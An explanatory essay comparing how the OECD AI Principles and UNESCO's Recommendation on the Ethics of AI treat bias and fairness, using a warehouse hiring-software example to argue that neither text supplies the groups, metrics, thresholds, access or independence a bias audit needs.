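# Bias in the OECD AI Principles and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI: why the texts contain no audit method

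## The two recommendations and the terms needed to read them

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) are intergovernmental texts on how people should build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries that compare and coordinate their policies. UNESCO is the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and nearly every country belongs to it. In both texts, governments ask those who build and use AI systems to respect fairness and avoid discrimination. Neither text contains a method for measuring bias, a limit on acceptable bias, or instructions for an audit, which is a documented check of a system by someone independent of its builders.

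### The OECD Recommendation

The OECD's committee for digital policy decided in May 2018 to form an expert group on AI. The group included more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's work into a draft, which the OECD Council, the organisation's governing body, adopted at a meeting of ministers on 22 May 2019. *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (AIhub, 2019) lists the first signatories as the 36 countries that were then OECD members, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. At their Osaka summit in June 2019, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed "G20 AI Principles" drawn from the OECD text, which brought its content to governments outside the OECD, including those of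 China and Russia.

The Recommendation has two substantive parts. The first consists of five principles for everyone with a stake in AI:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, a heading that also takes in fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

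The other part consists of five recommendations: that governments invest in AI research, foster the data and computing infrastructure AI needs, make their AI policies compatible with those of other countries, prepare workers for changes in the labour market, and cooperate internationally.

The Council has revised the text twice. On 8 November 2023 it changed only the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. On 3 May 2024 it added passages on disinformation, on misuse and on the ability to override or shut down a system that behaves in unwanted ways. It also moved the provisions on traceability and risk management into the accountability principle. The number of principles and recommendations did not change.

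An Adherent is a state that has signed up to the Recommendation, whether or not it belongs to the OECD. The OECD counts 47 Adherents in its overview of the principles, the same number, including the European Union, that the OECD (2024) gave when it announced the May 2024 revision. That count appears to be one short. In June 2025, Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) reported that Saudi Arabia had joined as one of ten Adherents from outside the OECD, which would bring the total to 48 with the 38 members.

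A country must adhere to the Recommendation to join the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental initiative that merged its work with the OECD's in July 2024. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, the country must also keep adhering to it, pay annual dues of 20,000 euros, and show a "proactive role" in responsible AI and an ability to nominate experts. None of these conditions involves inspecting the AI systems used in that country.

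### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's member states asked the organisation in November 2019 to prepare an international instrument on the ethics of AI. The General Conference, in which all 193 member states at the time had a vote, adopted the resulting Recommendation on 23 November 2021. UNESCO printed it the following year.

UNESCO's text is much longer than the OECD's and covers more subjects. It begins with four values, broad ideals such as human dignity and the flourishing of the environment. Ten principles then restate those ideals more concretely, and one of them concerns fairness and non-discrimination. The longest part sets out eleven areas of policy action: ethical impact assessment, ethical governance and stewardship, data policy, development and international cooperation, environment and ecosystems, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, economy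 and labour, and health and social well-being. The document ends with shorter parts on monitoring and promotion.

In paragraph 6 of UNESCO's Recommendation, the member states said they aimed both to state values and principles and to bring about their "practical realization" through concrete policy recommendations. This makes the lack of a measurement method more surprising in UNESCO's text than in the OECD's, whose drafters described their principles as "high-level".

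The United States was not a member of UNESCO when the General Conference adopted the Recommendation. It rejoined in 2023, but in July 2025 the State Department announced that the country would leave again on 31 December 2026, so it is still a member in early December 2026. A September 2026 report by the Chinese news site 环球网, *美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026), lists UNESCO among the bodies the United States has said it will leave. After it leaves, the United States will no longer be one of the states to which UNESCO addresses its Recommendation, but it will remain an Adherent to the OECD's.

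### Legal force

The OECD sorts its instruments by how strongly they bind. Decisions of the Council bind every member that did not abstain, and international agreements bind their parties. Recommendations are "not legally binding", but the OECD says they represent a "political commitment" and expects Adherents to do their best to implement them.

In the opening resolution of UNESCO's Recommendation, the General Conference instead recommends that member states apply the text "on a voluntary basis" by taking appropriate steps, "including whatever legislative or other measures may be required". States are free to do nothing, but if they act, UNESCO expects them to legislate where legislation is needed. UNESCO's constitution requires each member state to put a new recommendation before its competent authorities within a year and to report on what it has done about it, though it may report that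 it has done nothing.

Both instruments are therefore soft law, meaning written norms agreed by states or organisations that no court or authority can enforce as such. A job applicant cannot sue an employer for breaching the OECD's principle on human rights and fairness, and no inspector can issue a fine under UNESCO's text. Legislators can, however, copy soft law into statutes that courts do enforce. The OECD reports that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use its definition of an AI system in their laws or guidance, and the definition in the EU's AI Act, which is binding, follows it closely. A definition is easy to copy because it is complete as it stands, but neither text contains a test for bias that legislators could copy.

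The OECD follows up on its Recommendation at the level of countries. The Council has instructed its digital policy committee to report on how Adherents implement the text, within five years of the revision and at least every ten years after that. The committee's 2024 report concluded that Adherents were implementing the Recommendation and that it was a useful reference for national policy. Such a report can show that a country has an AI strategy whose headings match the Recommendation, but not whether a particular system treats people fairly.

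### Who and what the texts cover

Governments adopted both texts but addressed them to companies and individuals as well. The OECD Council calls on all "AI actors" to put the principles into practice according to their roles. An AI actor is anyone who plays an active part in building, deploying or operating an AI system. UNESCO uses the term more broadly, since its examples include end-users and universities, and its account of a system's life cycle includes trade and financing.

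A logistics company might use software to screen applicants for warehouse jobs. Under both texts, the software's developer and the company are AI actors. Under UNESCO's text, the recruiter who reads the scores is also an AI actor, and arguably so is an investor who funded the software's development. The OECD would count the applicants as "stakeholders" because the system affects them. Anyone checking the system first has to decide whose conduct to examine, because the developer, the company and the recruiter each control different parts of it and hold different records.

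The texts differ on what counts as AI. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Screening software that has learned from past hiring data easily fits this definition. It is less clear whether the definition covers a fixed table of points that a personnel manager wrote by hand, although such a table may treat applicants no better. UNESCO gives no single definition because, it says, one would have to change with the technology. It instead describes systems that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour".

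### Three meanings of "bias"

The OECD defines five terms at the start of its Recommendation, but bias is not one of them. In UNESCO's preamble, the member states express concern about biases "potentially resulting in discrimination", which implies that bias is distinct from discrimination and may lead to it. People who write about AI use "bias" in three senses, which the warehouse example can help distinguish.

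Suppose the software uses an applicant's answers and work history to estimate how much weight they can lift, and passes everyone whose estimate is 40 kilograms or more.

In statistics, bias is error that runs in one direction. If *e* is the software's estimate of the weight an applicant can lift and *t* is the true weight, the bias is the average of *e* − *t* over all applicants. Random errors cancel out in that average, but a steady error does not. If the software underestimates every applicant by 5 kilograms, its bias is −5 kilograms. This definition does not mention men and women or any other groups.

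Bias can also mean a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people, or in how well it performs for them. If the estimates are right on average for men but 5 kilograms too low for women, a woman who can lift 43 kilograms gets an estimate of about 38 and fails, while a man of the same strength passes. Here the statistical error differs between groups, and correcting it would help. But groups can also differ in their results without any error. If the developer improves the software until every estimate is exact, 120 of 200 male applicants might pass, and 20 of 100 female applicants. The selection rate, which is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, would then be 60% for men and 20% for women, a gap of 40 percentage points. Most tests of AI systems for bias are meant to measure bias in this group sense, which is also what the word "bias" means when used alone.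 Calling a difference biased in this sense leaves open whether it is wrongful.

The third sense of "biased" is unlawful discrimination, a legal conclusion that someone has treated people unequally in a way that the law of a particular place forbids. Discrimination law prohibits unequal treatment based on protected attributes, such as sex or ethnic origin, and the list of these attributes varies from country to country. Calculating that results are unequal is not enough to establish discrimination, because the law allows some unequal results and forbids others.

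### Direct and indirect discrimination

European law, like the law of many other countries, recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably because of a protected attribute. If the logistics company set its software to deduct points from women, it would be discriminating directly and would have very little room to defend itself. Removing the "sex" field from the application form does not rule out direct discrimination. In *Dekker* (1990), the European Court of Justice held that an employer who refuses to hire a woman because she is pregnant discriminates directly on grounds of sex, since only women can be refused for that reason. Software that marks applicants down for pregnancy or maternity leave could raise the same problem even if it never receives a person's sex as an input.

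Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that is the same for everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the person who applies it cannot justify it. The 40-kilogram requirement does not mention sex, but men pass it at three times the rate of women. Under EU law the company can still defend the requirement by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. If warehouse staff lift 40-kilogram sacks by hand all day and the company has no reasonable alternative, the defence may succeed. If forklifts move the sacks, it should fail. The selection rates are the same in both cases, 60% for men and 20% for women. Lawyers in the United States distinguish "disparate treatment" from "disparate impact", and an employer's defence in a disparate impact case depends on whether the requirement is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.

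Direct and indirect discrimination also require different evidence. Selection rates are the natural starting point for a claim of indirect discrimination, but they can miss direct discrimination. If the company marks down one woman because of her sex, she has a claim even when men and women pass at the same rate overall. To detect this, somebody would have to inspect the software, or give it two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores.

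### The question of compliance

Someone outside the logistics company, such as a trade union or a public authority, might want to know whether the screening software complies with the OECD's Recommendation or with UNESCO's. Since both are soft law, "complies" means only that the software and the people who run it act as the governments asked, not that the company has met a legal duty. The outsider could compare selection rates, measure the errors in the estimates for men and for women, or test pairs of matching applications, and the three checks might well give different answers. A gap of 40 percentage points might count as a failure or as acceptable given the work. The company might also refuse to hand over its records. What would someone have to do to check whether a given AI system complies?

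## What the OECD and UNESCO texts say about bias and fairness

The OECD Recommendation has few provisions on bias and fairness. The word "bias" occurs in it only twice, and only one of its principles mentions fairness. UNESCO's Recommendation has a full principle on fairness and non-discrimination, and further provisions on bias, stereotyping and data in its policy areas on governance, data, gender and health.

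### The OECD's provisions

Fairness falls under the OECD's principle 1.2. Under part (a), AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights, and "democratic and human-centred values" throughout a system's life. These include non-discrimination and equality, which the OECD lists first, and fairness, which comes near the end, after freedom, dignity, autonomy, privacy and diversity. The OECD does not define any of these terms. It lists fairness and non-discrimination separately, presumably because it thinks a system could avoid discrimination and still be unfair, but it does not explain the difference.

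Under part (b), AI actors should put "mechanisms and safeguards" in place, and the only example is "capacity for human agency and oversight". At the logistics company that screens applicants for warehouse jobs, this could mean a recruiter who can overrule the software. The recruiter might notice an absurd score, but would probably not notice that men pass at three times the rate of women, because seeing that requires adding up many results.

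On its AI policy website, the OECD explains principle 1.2 in more detail. It mentions human rights impact assessments, in which an organisation examines how its system may affect people's rights, and due diligence, a company's continuing process of finding, reducing and reporting the harms it is involved in. It also mentions codes of conduct, quality labels and certification. It does not give a definition of fairness or a formula for any of them.

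Principle 1.5(c), on accountability, mentions bias itself. AI actors should apply "a systematic risk management approach" to every phase of a system's life, and the OECD lists "harmful bias" among the risks, along with risks to safety, privacy, labour rights and intellectual property. A company can manage a risk by identifying it, judging how serious it is and deciding to accept it. If the logistics company found the gap between men and women, recorded it and concluded that the job justified it, it would arguably have done what 1.5(c) describes, even if the conclusion was wrong.

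Under Principle 2.1(b), governments "should consider" public investment in open-source tools and open datasets "that are representative", and should encourage private investment in them. The aim is an environment for research and development "that is free of harmful bias". This is the strongest phrase about bias in the OECD's text, but it describes the conditions for research, not any particular product. The OECD also does not specify whom the datasets should represent. In the warehouse example, 100 of the 300 applicants were women. A dataset with a third of its records from women would represent the applicants but not the working-age population, about half of whom are women.

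In *The Gender Code*, a comparison of how international AI texts treat gender, Cupać (2025) points out that the OECD principles mention gender only once, in principle 1.1 on inclusive growth. Under that principle, all stakeholders should pursue beneficial outcomes "such as" reducing "economic, social, gender and other inequalities". Rejected applicants count as stakeholders, so the OECD asks even them to reduce inequality. The words "such as" make less inequality one example of a good outcome, alongside more creativity and a protected environment.

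### Changes to the OECD text since 2019

In 2019, the OECD gave principle 1.2 the heading "Human-centred values and fairness". The current heading names the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, "including fairness and privacy". In its review of the Recommendation's first five years, the OECD (2024) explained that the heading could match the text better and should mention privacy, which had become a pressing concern with generative AI. The OECD also moved non-discrimination and equality to the top of the list of values. In 2019 they came after freedom, dignity, autonomy and privacy. The OECD does not rank the values, and what AI actors should do about fairness is the same as before, so these changes do not necessarily make fairness less important or non-discrimination more important.

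The change to the risk provision is more substantial. In 2019 the provision was part of principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, and it listed "privacy, digital security, safety and bias" among the risks to manage. The OECD moved it to the accountability principle because, as the review explained, risk management concerns all the principles, not only safety. It also changed "bias" to "harmful bias", saying that the provision should not cover "all bias" but, for example, bias that results in unfairness or discrimination, or that strengthens stereotypes and inequalities.

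There is a good case for the adjective, because the 2019 wording, taken literally, covered every systematic difference between groups, including deliberate and useful ones. For example, a health service may use software that invites many women and hardly any men to breast cancer screening, which is bias in the group sense but not something anyone would want the health service to remove.

But under the current wording, someone has to decide whether a bias is harmful before the duty to manage it applies, and the OECD provides no test for this. Its review offers a partly circular explanation, describing harmful bias as bias that leads to unfairness, when the OECD has not defined fairness. The change also helps an employer who would rather not look into a gap between men and women. The 2019 wording required the employer to treat the gap as a risk before trying to justify it, whereas the employer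 can now say at the outset that the gap is harmless because the job requires strength.

In principle 2.1(b), the OECD replaced "inappropriate bias" with "harmful bias" to keep the text consistent. The G20 AI Principles, drawn from the 2019 text, predate both changes.

The OECD revised its AI Principles mainly for reasons other than bias. *Evolving with innovation*, which presents the OECD's update to the public, emphasizes safety, privacy, intellectual property and the integrity of information.

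### UNESCO's principle of fairness and non-discrimination

Under paragraph 28 of UNESCO's text, AI actors should promote social justice and "safeguard fairness and non-discrimination of any ...", in line with international law. The reference to international law gives non-discrimination some content. The preamble lists treaties on racial discrimination, discrimination against women, and discrimination in employment. The 1958 employment convention defines discrimination and exempts distinctions based on the inherent requirements of a job. The preamble lists no treaty that defines fairness in a comparable way.

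The rest of paragraph 28 is mostly about access. UNESCO wants the benefits of AI to reach everyone, including people of different ages and languages, people with disabilities, and girls and women. Member states should promote equity among all persons regardless of thirteen listed characteristics, including race, gender, religion and disability, "and any other grounds". This list applies to "access to and participation in the AI system life cycle", so it concerns who gets to use AI and help build it and does not directly address how a system treats the people it assesses.

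Someone checking the warehouse software could still use the list to decide which groups to compare. But because the list is open-ended, they could never be sure they had compared enough groups. UNESCO also does not specify whether to combine characteristics, even though doing so can change the result. Cupać cites a 2018 study in which the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial facial recognition software misclassified dark-skinned women far more often than light-skinned men. A comparison by sex alone, or by skin colour alone, would have shown a smaller gap.

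Paragraph 29 deals with bias in the systems themselves. It says AI actors should "make all reasonable efforts to minimize and avoid reinforcing or perpetuating" biased or discriminatory applications and outcomes "to ensure fairness of such systems". UNESCO, unlike the OECD, thus explicitly connects fairness with reducing bias. The words "reinforcing or perpetuating" imply that the bias may be older than the system, and paragraph 2(c) also warns that algorithms can "reproduce and reinforce existing biases". For example, if a company has rarely hired women and trains its software on those decisions, the software may perpetuate a bias without adding any of its own.

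Paragraph 29 also calls for remedies against discrimination and "biased algorithmic determination". On a literal reading, a rejected applicant should have a remedy for a biased decision even when it is not unlawful discrimination. UNESCO does not specify who should provide the remedy.

### Minimising bias and eliminating it

Summaries of UNESCO's text sometimes make it sound stricter than it is. Cupać, for example, writes that its framework on gender recognises the importance of "eliminating gender bias and other harms from AI systems". UNESCO uses the verb "eliminate" twice, neither time about bias. Under paragraph 89, member states should ensure that AI does not widen existing gender gaps and should "instead eliminate those gaps". These include gaps in pay, education, top management and unpaid care work, which are features of society rather than of a particular system. Paragraph 27 applies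 the verb to "unwanted harms (safety risks)" and vulnerabilities to attack.

The stricter reading has some support in UNESCO's Recommendation. Paragraph 27 covers unwanted harms, and a biased rejection is certainly one, but UNESCO's gloss in brackets limits the paragraph to safety, and fairness has a separate principle. Paragraph 25 is broader and calls for measures to preclude harm where a system might harm people or their human rights. The best support is in paragraph 90, under which member states should make sure that "gender stereotyping and discriminatory biases" do not find their way into AI systems, and should "identify and proactively redress" them. A government that fully succeeded in this would have eliminated those biases.

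Cupać's summary is close to what UNESCO asks of governments on gender, but it does not fit paragraph 29, the general provision under which companies and other AI actors should make reasonable efforts to minimise bias. UNESCO also used cautious wording in a flyer about the Recommendation, which describes the gender policy area as designed to "help address biases and stereotypes in algorithms".

An auditor who finds a bias also has to find out what the company did about it and what else it could reasonably have done, because paragraph 29 of UNESCO's Recommendation doesn't require companies to eliminate bias.

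### Stereotyping, data, gender and health

Under paragraph 66 of UNESCO's Recommendation, member states should set up mechanisms that require AI actors to "disclose and combat any kind of stereotyping" in data and in the outcomes of AI systems, "whether by design or by negligence". The paragraph does not use the word "reasonable", and because it covers negligence, a company could not excuse itself by showing that it had not intended the stereotype. The duty to disclose is also unusually firm, whereas in paragraph 39 UNESCO says only that transparency "may" include insight into whether fairness measures are in place.

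UNESCO's Recommendation does not define stereotyping, and a comparison of pass rates would not necessarily reveal it. Suppose the warehouse software lowers its estimate of a woman's strength because women lift less on average. Even if the average is correct, a woman who can lift 50 kilograms gets a score that partly reflects other women's strength. To find this, a checker would have to compare the scores of men and women of the same strength.

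The texts also differ on what counts as good data. In paragraph 67, UNESCO asks member states for policies that promote diversity in training datasets and development teams, and this diversity should "reflect their populations". That is more specific than the OECD's "representative" because it identifies a population to compare with, but it may be the wrong target for reducing bias. If a minority makes up 1% of a country's population, a dataset of 2,000 job records that mirrors the country contains about 20 records from that minority, too few to tell whether the software works well for them. Collecting extra records from the minority would help, but the dataset would then no longer reflect the population.

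Paragraph 76 comes closest to what measuring bias requires. Member states should encourage standards for annotating datasets, including "disaggregating data on gender and other bases", which means breaking the data down by group. Without knowing which applicants are women, nobody can calculate the selection rate for women. But UNESCO's stated purpose is only to let people see easily how a dataset came about and what properties it has. The provision covers a system's input data, not its decisions. Software trained on data with equal numbers of men and women can still underestimate women, for instance if the women's records are older or less accurate.

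The gender policy area adds that ethical impact assessments should include "a transversal gender perspective", meaning that assessors should consider gender throughout. Under paragraph 87, member states "must", rather than "should", ensure that AI does not violate the rights of girls and women. Cupać concludes that UNESCO leaves "less room for interpretation" about the place of gender than the OECD does. That is fair as to whether AI actors and governments should consider gender at all, but neither text specifies how large a difference between women and men is acceptable.

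Paragraph 123(a) of UNESCO's Recommendation asks member states to ensure "oversight to minimize and mitigate bias" when they regulate AI for prediction, detection and treatment in health care. The provision does not mention groups, so "bias" could have its statistical meaning and cover software that underestimates tumour size equally in all patients. A regulator would have good reason to look for such errors as well as for differences between groups.

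### Types of duty and who has them

The provisions create different types of duty, none of them legally binding, because both texts are soft law. A duty of effort requires trying, a duty of outcome requires bringing about a result, and a duty of process requires setting up or carrying out a procedure. The table below cites the OECD text by principle and the UNESCO text by paragraph. Where a provision mixes several types, the table shows the dominant one.

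| Provision | Who should act | Type of duty | What they should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle 1.1 | All stakeholders | Effort | Pursue good outcomes, such as less inequality |
| Principle 1.2(a) | AI actors | Outcome | Respect non-discrimination, fairness and other values |
| Principle 1.2(b) | AI actors | Process | Put mechanisms and safeguards in place |
| Principle 1.5(c) | AI actors | Process | Manage risks, including harmful bias |
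| Principle 2.1(b) | Governments | Effort | Consider investing in representative datasets |
| Paragraph 28 | AI actors | Outcome | Safeguard fairness and non-discrimination |
| Paragraph 28 | Member states | Effort | Work to widen access to AI |
| Paragraph 29 | AI actors | Effort | Minimise biased outcomes and avoid reinforcing them |
| Paragraph 29 | Not specified | Outcome | Make an effective remedy available |
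| Paragraph 66 | Member states | Process | Require AI actors to disclose and combat stereotyping |
| Paragraph 67 | Member states | Process | Adopt policies for diverse datasets and teams |
| Paragraph 76 | Member states | Effort | Promote good datasets and data broken down by group |
| Paragraphs 89 and 90 | Member states | Outcome | Close gender gaps and keep gender bias out of AI systems |
| Paragraph 123(a) | Member states | Process | Ensure oversight of bias in health care AI |

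AI actors have duties of outcome only for fairness and non-discrimination in general. Where the texts explicitly mention bias in AI systems, their duties are of effort or process. The demanding duties of outcome in paragraphs 89 and 90 fall on states. If a trade union accused the logistics company of ignoring paragraph 90, the company could truthfully reply that the paragraph is addressed to states. Paragraph 66 would affect the company only once its government had set up the mechanism. A public employment agency using the same software would be in a different position, because under paragraph 4 member states are both AI actors and regulators.

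### What the qualifiers change

Several of these duties contain qualifying phrases. Under the OECD's principle 1.2(b), for example, safeguards should be "appropriate to the context". This is sensible, since software that recommends songs needs fewer safeguards than software that rejects job applicants. But the OECD does not specify who judges the context. In practice the company judges first, and if a trade union thinks the context calls for more safeguards, the text provides no way to settle the disagreement.

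The same safeguards should be "consistent with the state of the art". This can raise the demand over time, because a check that was good enough in 2019 may be outdated now, but it can also lower it, since nobody has to use a method that does not exist yet. The OECD does not say whether the state of the art means the best method known to researchers or the one competent companies normally use.

For some faults the answer would be the same either way. If the warehouse software underestimates women's lifting capacity by 5 kilograms, simply comparing its estimates with real lifting tests would reveal the error, and the developer would have no excuse for missing it. Researchers agree less about how to measure bias in a chatbot's free-text summaries of applicants, so its developer could argue that the state of the art requires little.

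Under principle 1.2(a), AI actors should respect fairness, and the text does not qualify this duty by context or the state of the art. But under principle 1.5(a), they are accountable for respecting the principles according to their roles, the context and the state of the art. Those qualifiers therefore apply when someone tries to hold a company to its duty.

UNESCO's paragraph 29 asks only for "reasonable" efforts. Suppose the software's estimates are now exact, and women pass less often only because of the 40-kilogram requirement. With a 2,000-euro lifting trolley, the company could lower the requirement to 25 kilograms, and many more women would pass. Most people would call buying the trolley a reasonable effort. Rebuilding the warehouse around conveyor belts for 3 million euros might have the same effect, but most people would not expect that of a small company. UNESCO gives no guidance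 for the cases in between.

Many laws also use the word "reasonable", which works there because courts apply it in case after case and people can learn its meaning from the decisions. No court hears cases under UNESCO's Recommendation, so its "reasonable" will not become more precise in this way. The word "all" before it does set a minimum, though. A company that has its applicants' results but has never compared those of men and women can hardly claim to have made all reasonable efforts, since the comparison would take very little work.

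Paragraph 64 of UNESCO's Recommendation calls for international standards that describe "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", so that people can assess systems objectively and determine how far they comply. It does not call for such standards on fairness. Paragraph 133 comes closer to fairness by calling for indicators and targets, including specific targets for disadvantaged groups, to evaluate AI policies and the impact of AI systems. However, it leaves others to develop the indicators and does not mention bias.

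### Fairness between countries and languages

UNESCO's idea of fairness also covers the distribution of AI across the world. Under paragraph 28, member states should promote access to AI systems with locally relevant content and respect for multilingualism. The most technologically advanced countries have "a responsibility of solidarity with the least advanced", and sharing the benefits of AI should contribute to "a fairer world order". Paragraph 30 adds that digital and knowledge divides within and between countries need attention, so that "every person is treated equitably". Under paragraph 120, developers from countries with ethical standards for AI should follow those standards when exporting to countries without them.

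The OECD's text addresses the same subject, but not as part of fairness. In the preamble, the Council recognises that AI may have "disparate effects within, and between societies and economies". Principle 2.5 calls for cooperation that includes developing countries, and principle 2.4, on the labour market, says governments should aim for benefits that are "broadly and fairly shared". Principle 1.2, which lists fairness as a value, does not mention countries or languages.

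The OECD and UNESCO texts can lead to different findings about the same product. Suppose a company sells speech recognition software to hospitals in Senegal, and the software understands French but not Wolof, the country's most widely spoken language. Among French speakers, it makes equally few errors for women and men. Someone checking it against the OECD's principle 1.2 might compare those error rates and find nothing wrong, unless they argued that "equality" or "diversity" also covers language. Under UNESCO's paragraph 28, the absence of Wolof is a question of fairness, although UNESCO does not specify how many languages a company should offer and gives the task of widening access mainly to governments. The error rates would not help answer that question, because patients who speak only Wolof do not appear in the software's records.

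## What a bias audit requires, and which parts the texts supply

Somebody would have to audit the warehouse software to find out whether it complies with either text. People who write about AI use "audit" for anything from a list of questions to an investigation by journalists, but professional auditors use the word more narrowly.

### The definition of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). The auditor gathers objective evidence and evaluates it "to determine the extent to which the audit criteria are fulfilled". Audit criteria are the requirements with which the auditor compares the evidence to reach a finding of conformity or nonconformity. ISO (2018) had already published this definition,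 so the OECD and UNESCO could have used it in their texts.

ISO also expects auditors who work separately to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances, which is a useful test for any set of criteria. Two auditors given only the words "AI actors should respect fairness" could examine the same software without making mistakes and still disagree about whether it complies.

ISO allows a company to audit itself, a customer to audit its supplier, and a certification body or public authority to audit either. An ISO note reproduced in *Audit*, a page from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), requires at minimum that auditors follow a procedure and not be responsible for what they audit.

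*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) compares AI audits with aerospace audits, which are held to stricter conditions. Aerospace auditors are external and independent, follow a standard or certification framework, and test at the level of the requirement, so a requirement for a whole aircraft needs a test of the whole aircraft. The paper reviews 58 documents about AI audits that look beyond the model to its connections and surroundings. Only 44.8% used the term "auditor", mostly without giving the auditor's position or qualifications, and 65.5% proposed a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one.

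### Impact assessment, due diligence, certification and red teaming

Suppose the logistics company and a trade union agree that women's selection rate must be at least half of men's. They ask a statistician who had no part in building or buying the software to check. She examines the 300 applications, finds that 60% of the men and 20% of the women passed, and reports in writing that the software fails, because 20 is a third of 60. Her check is an audit even though the limit of one half is arbitrary.

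The statistician's check was not an impact assessment, which might also cover whether the software discourages older people from applying and could end without a pass or a fail. It was not due diligence either, because that is a continuing process and she did only one check. Nor did she issue a certificate, which is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard, though a certification body might rely on her finding when deciding whether to issue one.

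Red teaming means attacking a system to discover how it fails. A red team might invent applications until the software rejected one from a clearly well-qualified woman. That would expose a fault but not show how often it occurs or whether women's selection rate is below the agreed limit.

Measuring is not enough for an audit either. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on safety and security at the companies with the most capable AI, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system's properties. A developer's table of error rates for men and women would be an evaluation in this sense. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit also needs meaningful standards to check a company against.

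### Principles as audit criteria

Soft law can, in principle, serve as an audit criterion. ISO allows policies as audit criteria, and the engineering association IEEE includes guidelines in its definition of an audit. Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) that a company's staff audit an AI system before launch against the company's own AI principles. They acknowledged the criticism that such principles are vague, but thought the principles could guide auditors in the absence of more formal standards.

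Raji and colleagues' framework has five stages. The auditors review the system's purpose and the principles that apply to it, map the people involved and the ways the system could fail, collect documents, test the system, and reflect on the results. To illustrate the framework, Raji and colleagues invented a company whose client wants software that screens for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child in danger. They write that choosing which error to avoid first "is a question about values", which nobody can answer without stating the values of the organisation or team.

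An audit team can still carry out an audit under vague principles if it states its values. But a team at another company could start from the same principles, rank the errors in the opposite order and reach the opposite finding. The framework works best inside one organisation, where managers can set the ranking for everyone. The OECD and UNESCO texts are addressed to thousands of organisations that have no common management.

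### Seven components of a bias audit

For a bias audit, ISO's general definition translates into seven components:

- the system and the use under audit
- the groups to compare
- the metric
- the threshold
- the data, and access to them
- the auditor's independence
- what follows from a failure

In ISO's terms, the system and its use are the audit scope, and the groups, metric and threshold are the audit criteria. ISO's definition of an audit ends with evaluating the evidence, so the consequences of a failure are, strictly speaking, outside the audit, but an audit without consequences may change nothing.

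The warehouse software produces a score, and then a recruiter decides. An auditor who checks only the scores will miss a recruiter who overrules the software mostly in favour of men. Davis and colleagues similarly criticise an audit of skin cancer software for claiming to cover whole systems when it measured only the models. Software also changes, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which it remains valid.

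A bias audit must specify which groups to compare, because a company that chooses them itself can leave out the comparison that looks worst. Suppose that 60 of the 100 female applicants are under 40 and 18 of them pass, while only 2 of the 40 older women do. The selection rate is 20% for all women, but 30% for the younger women and 5% for the older ones. Raji and colleagues use a smile detector as another example. Women make up 58.1% of the photo collection behind it, which looks fairly balanced, but 77.8% of the people are 45 or younger.

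**Metric.** A fairness metric is a formula for comparing a system's results across groups. If the software's estimates are exact, an auditor who compares errors will pass it, while one who compares selection rates may fail it. Without a prescribed metric, the company can hire the auditor who compares errors. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should be able to define metrics instead of accepting the company's choice. That helps prevent the company from choosing a flattering metric, but the finding then depends on the auditor.

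The **threshold** is the value of a metric beyond which a system fails. Suppose the company lowers the lifting requirement, and 60% of men and 51% of women now pass. The impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, is 51/60, or 0.85. The software passes if the threshold is 0.8 and fails if it is 0.9. If there is no threshold, as in New York City's audit law for hiring software, the auditor can only report the number. Many AI audits seem to stop there. In the review by Davis and colleagues, 53.4% of the documents included numerical results, but only 34.5% included a pass, fail or similar outcome.

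If the application form doesn't ask for sex, the auditor may be unable to compare selection rates for men and women. The strength estimates are harder to check, because the company sees only how much the people it hired can lift, and the most serious errors may concern women it rejected. The auditor might have to invite some of those women to a lifting test. Raji and colleagues note that external auditors often see only a model's outputs, because companies protect training data as trade secrets, whereas internal auditors have direct access. Auditors with better access are therefore often less independent. To give outsiders more access, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting some members of an outside team see confidential material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

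**Independence.** An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) treats independence as a matter of degree. The least independent auditors are the people responsible for the system, followed by another team that reports to the same managers, and then a separate firm that the audited company pays, which is how most outside audits of algorithms work today. The most independent auditor is appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company and has enforceable rights of access.

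Ghanem and Al-Bander designed their scale for AI agents, which act with little supervision, but its grades for who controls the auditor also fit the warehouse software. They also ask whether the audited company could have altered the evidence, and they grade the whole audit by its weakest aspect. An audit therefore gets a low grade if it relies on records the company could have edited, even if the auditor has the top grade for independence. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), AI audits still lack essential conditions such as disclosure of conflicts of interest and fair selection and rotation of audit firms.

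**Consequences.** If failing the audit has no consequences, the company can file the statistician's report and keep using the software. Somebody has to decide whether the company must stop using it, repair it by a deadline or compensate the women it rejected, and whether an auditor will check again.

### The two texts compared

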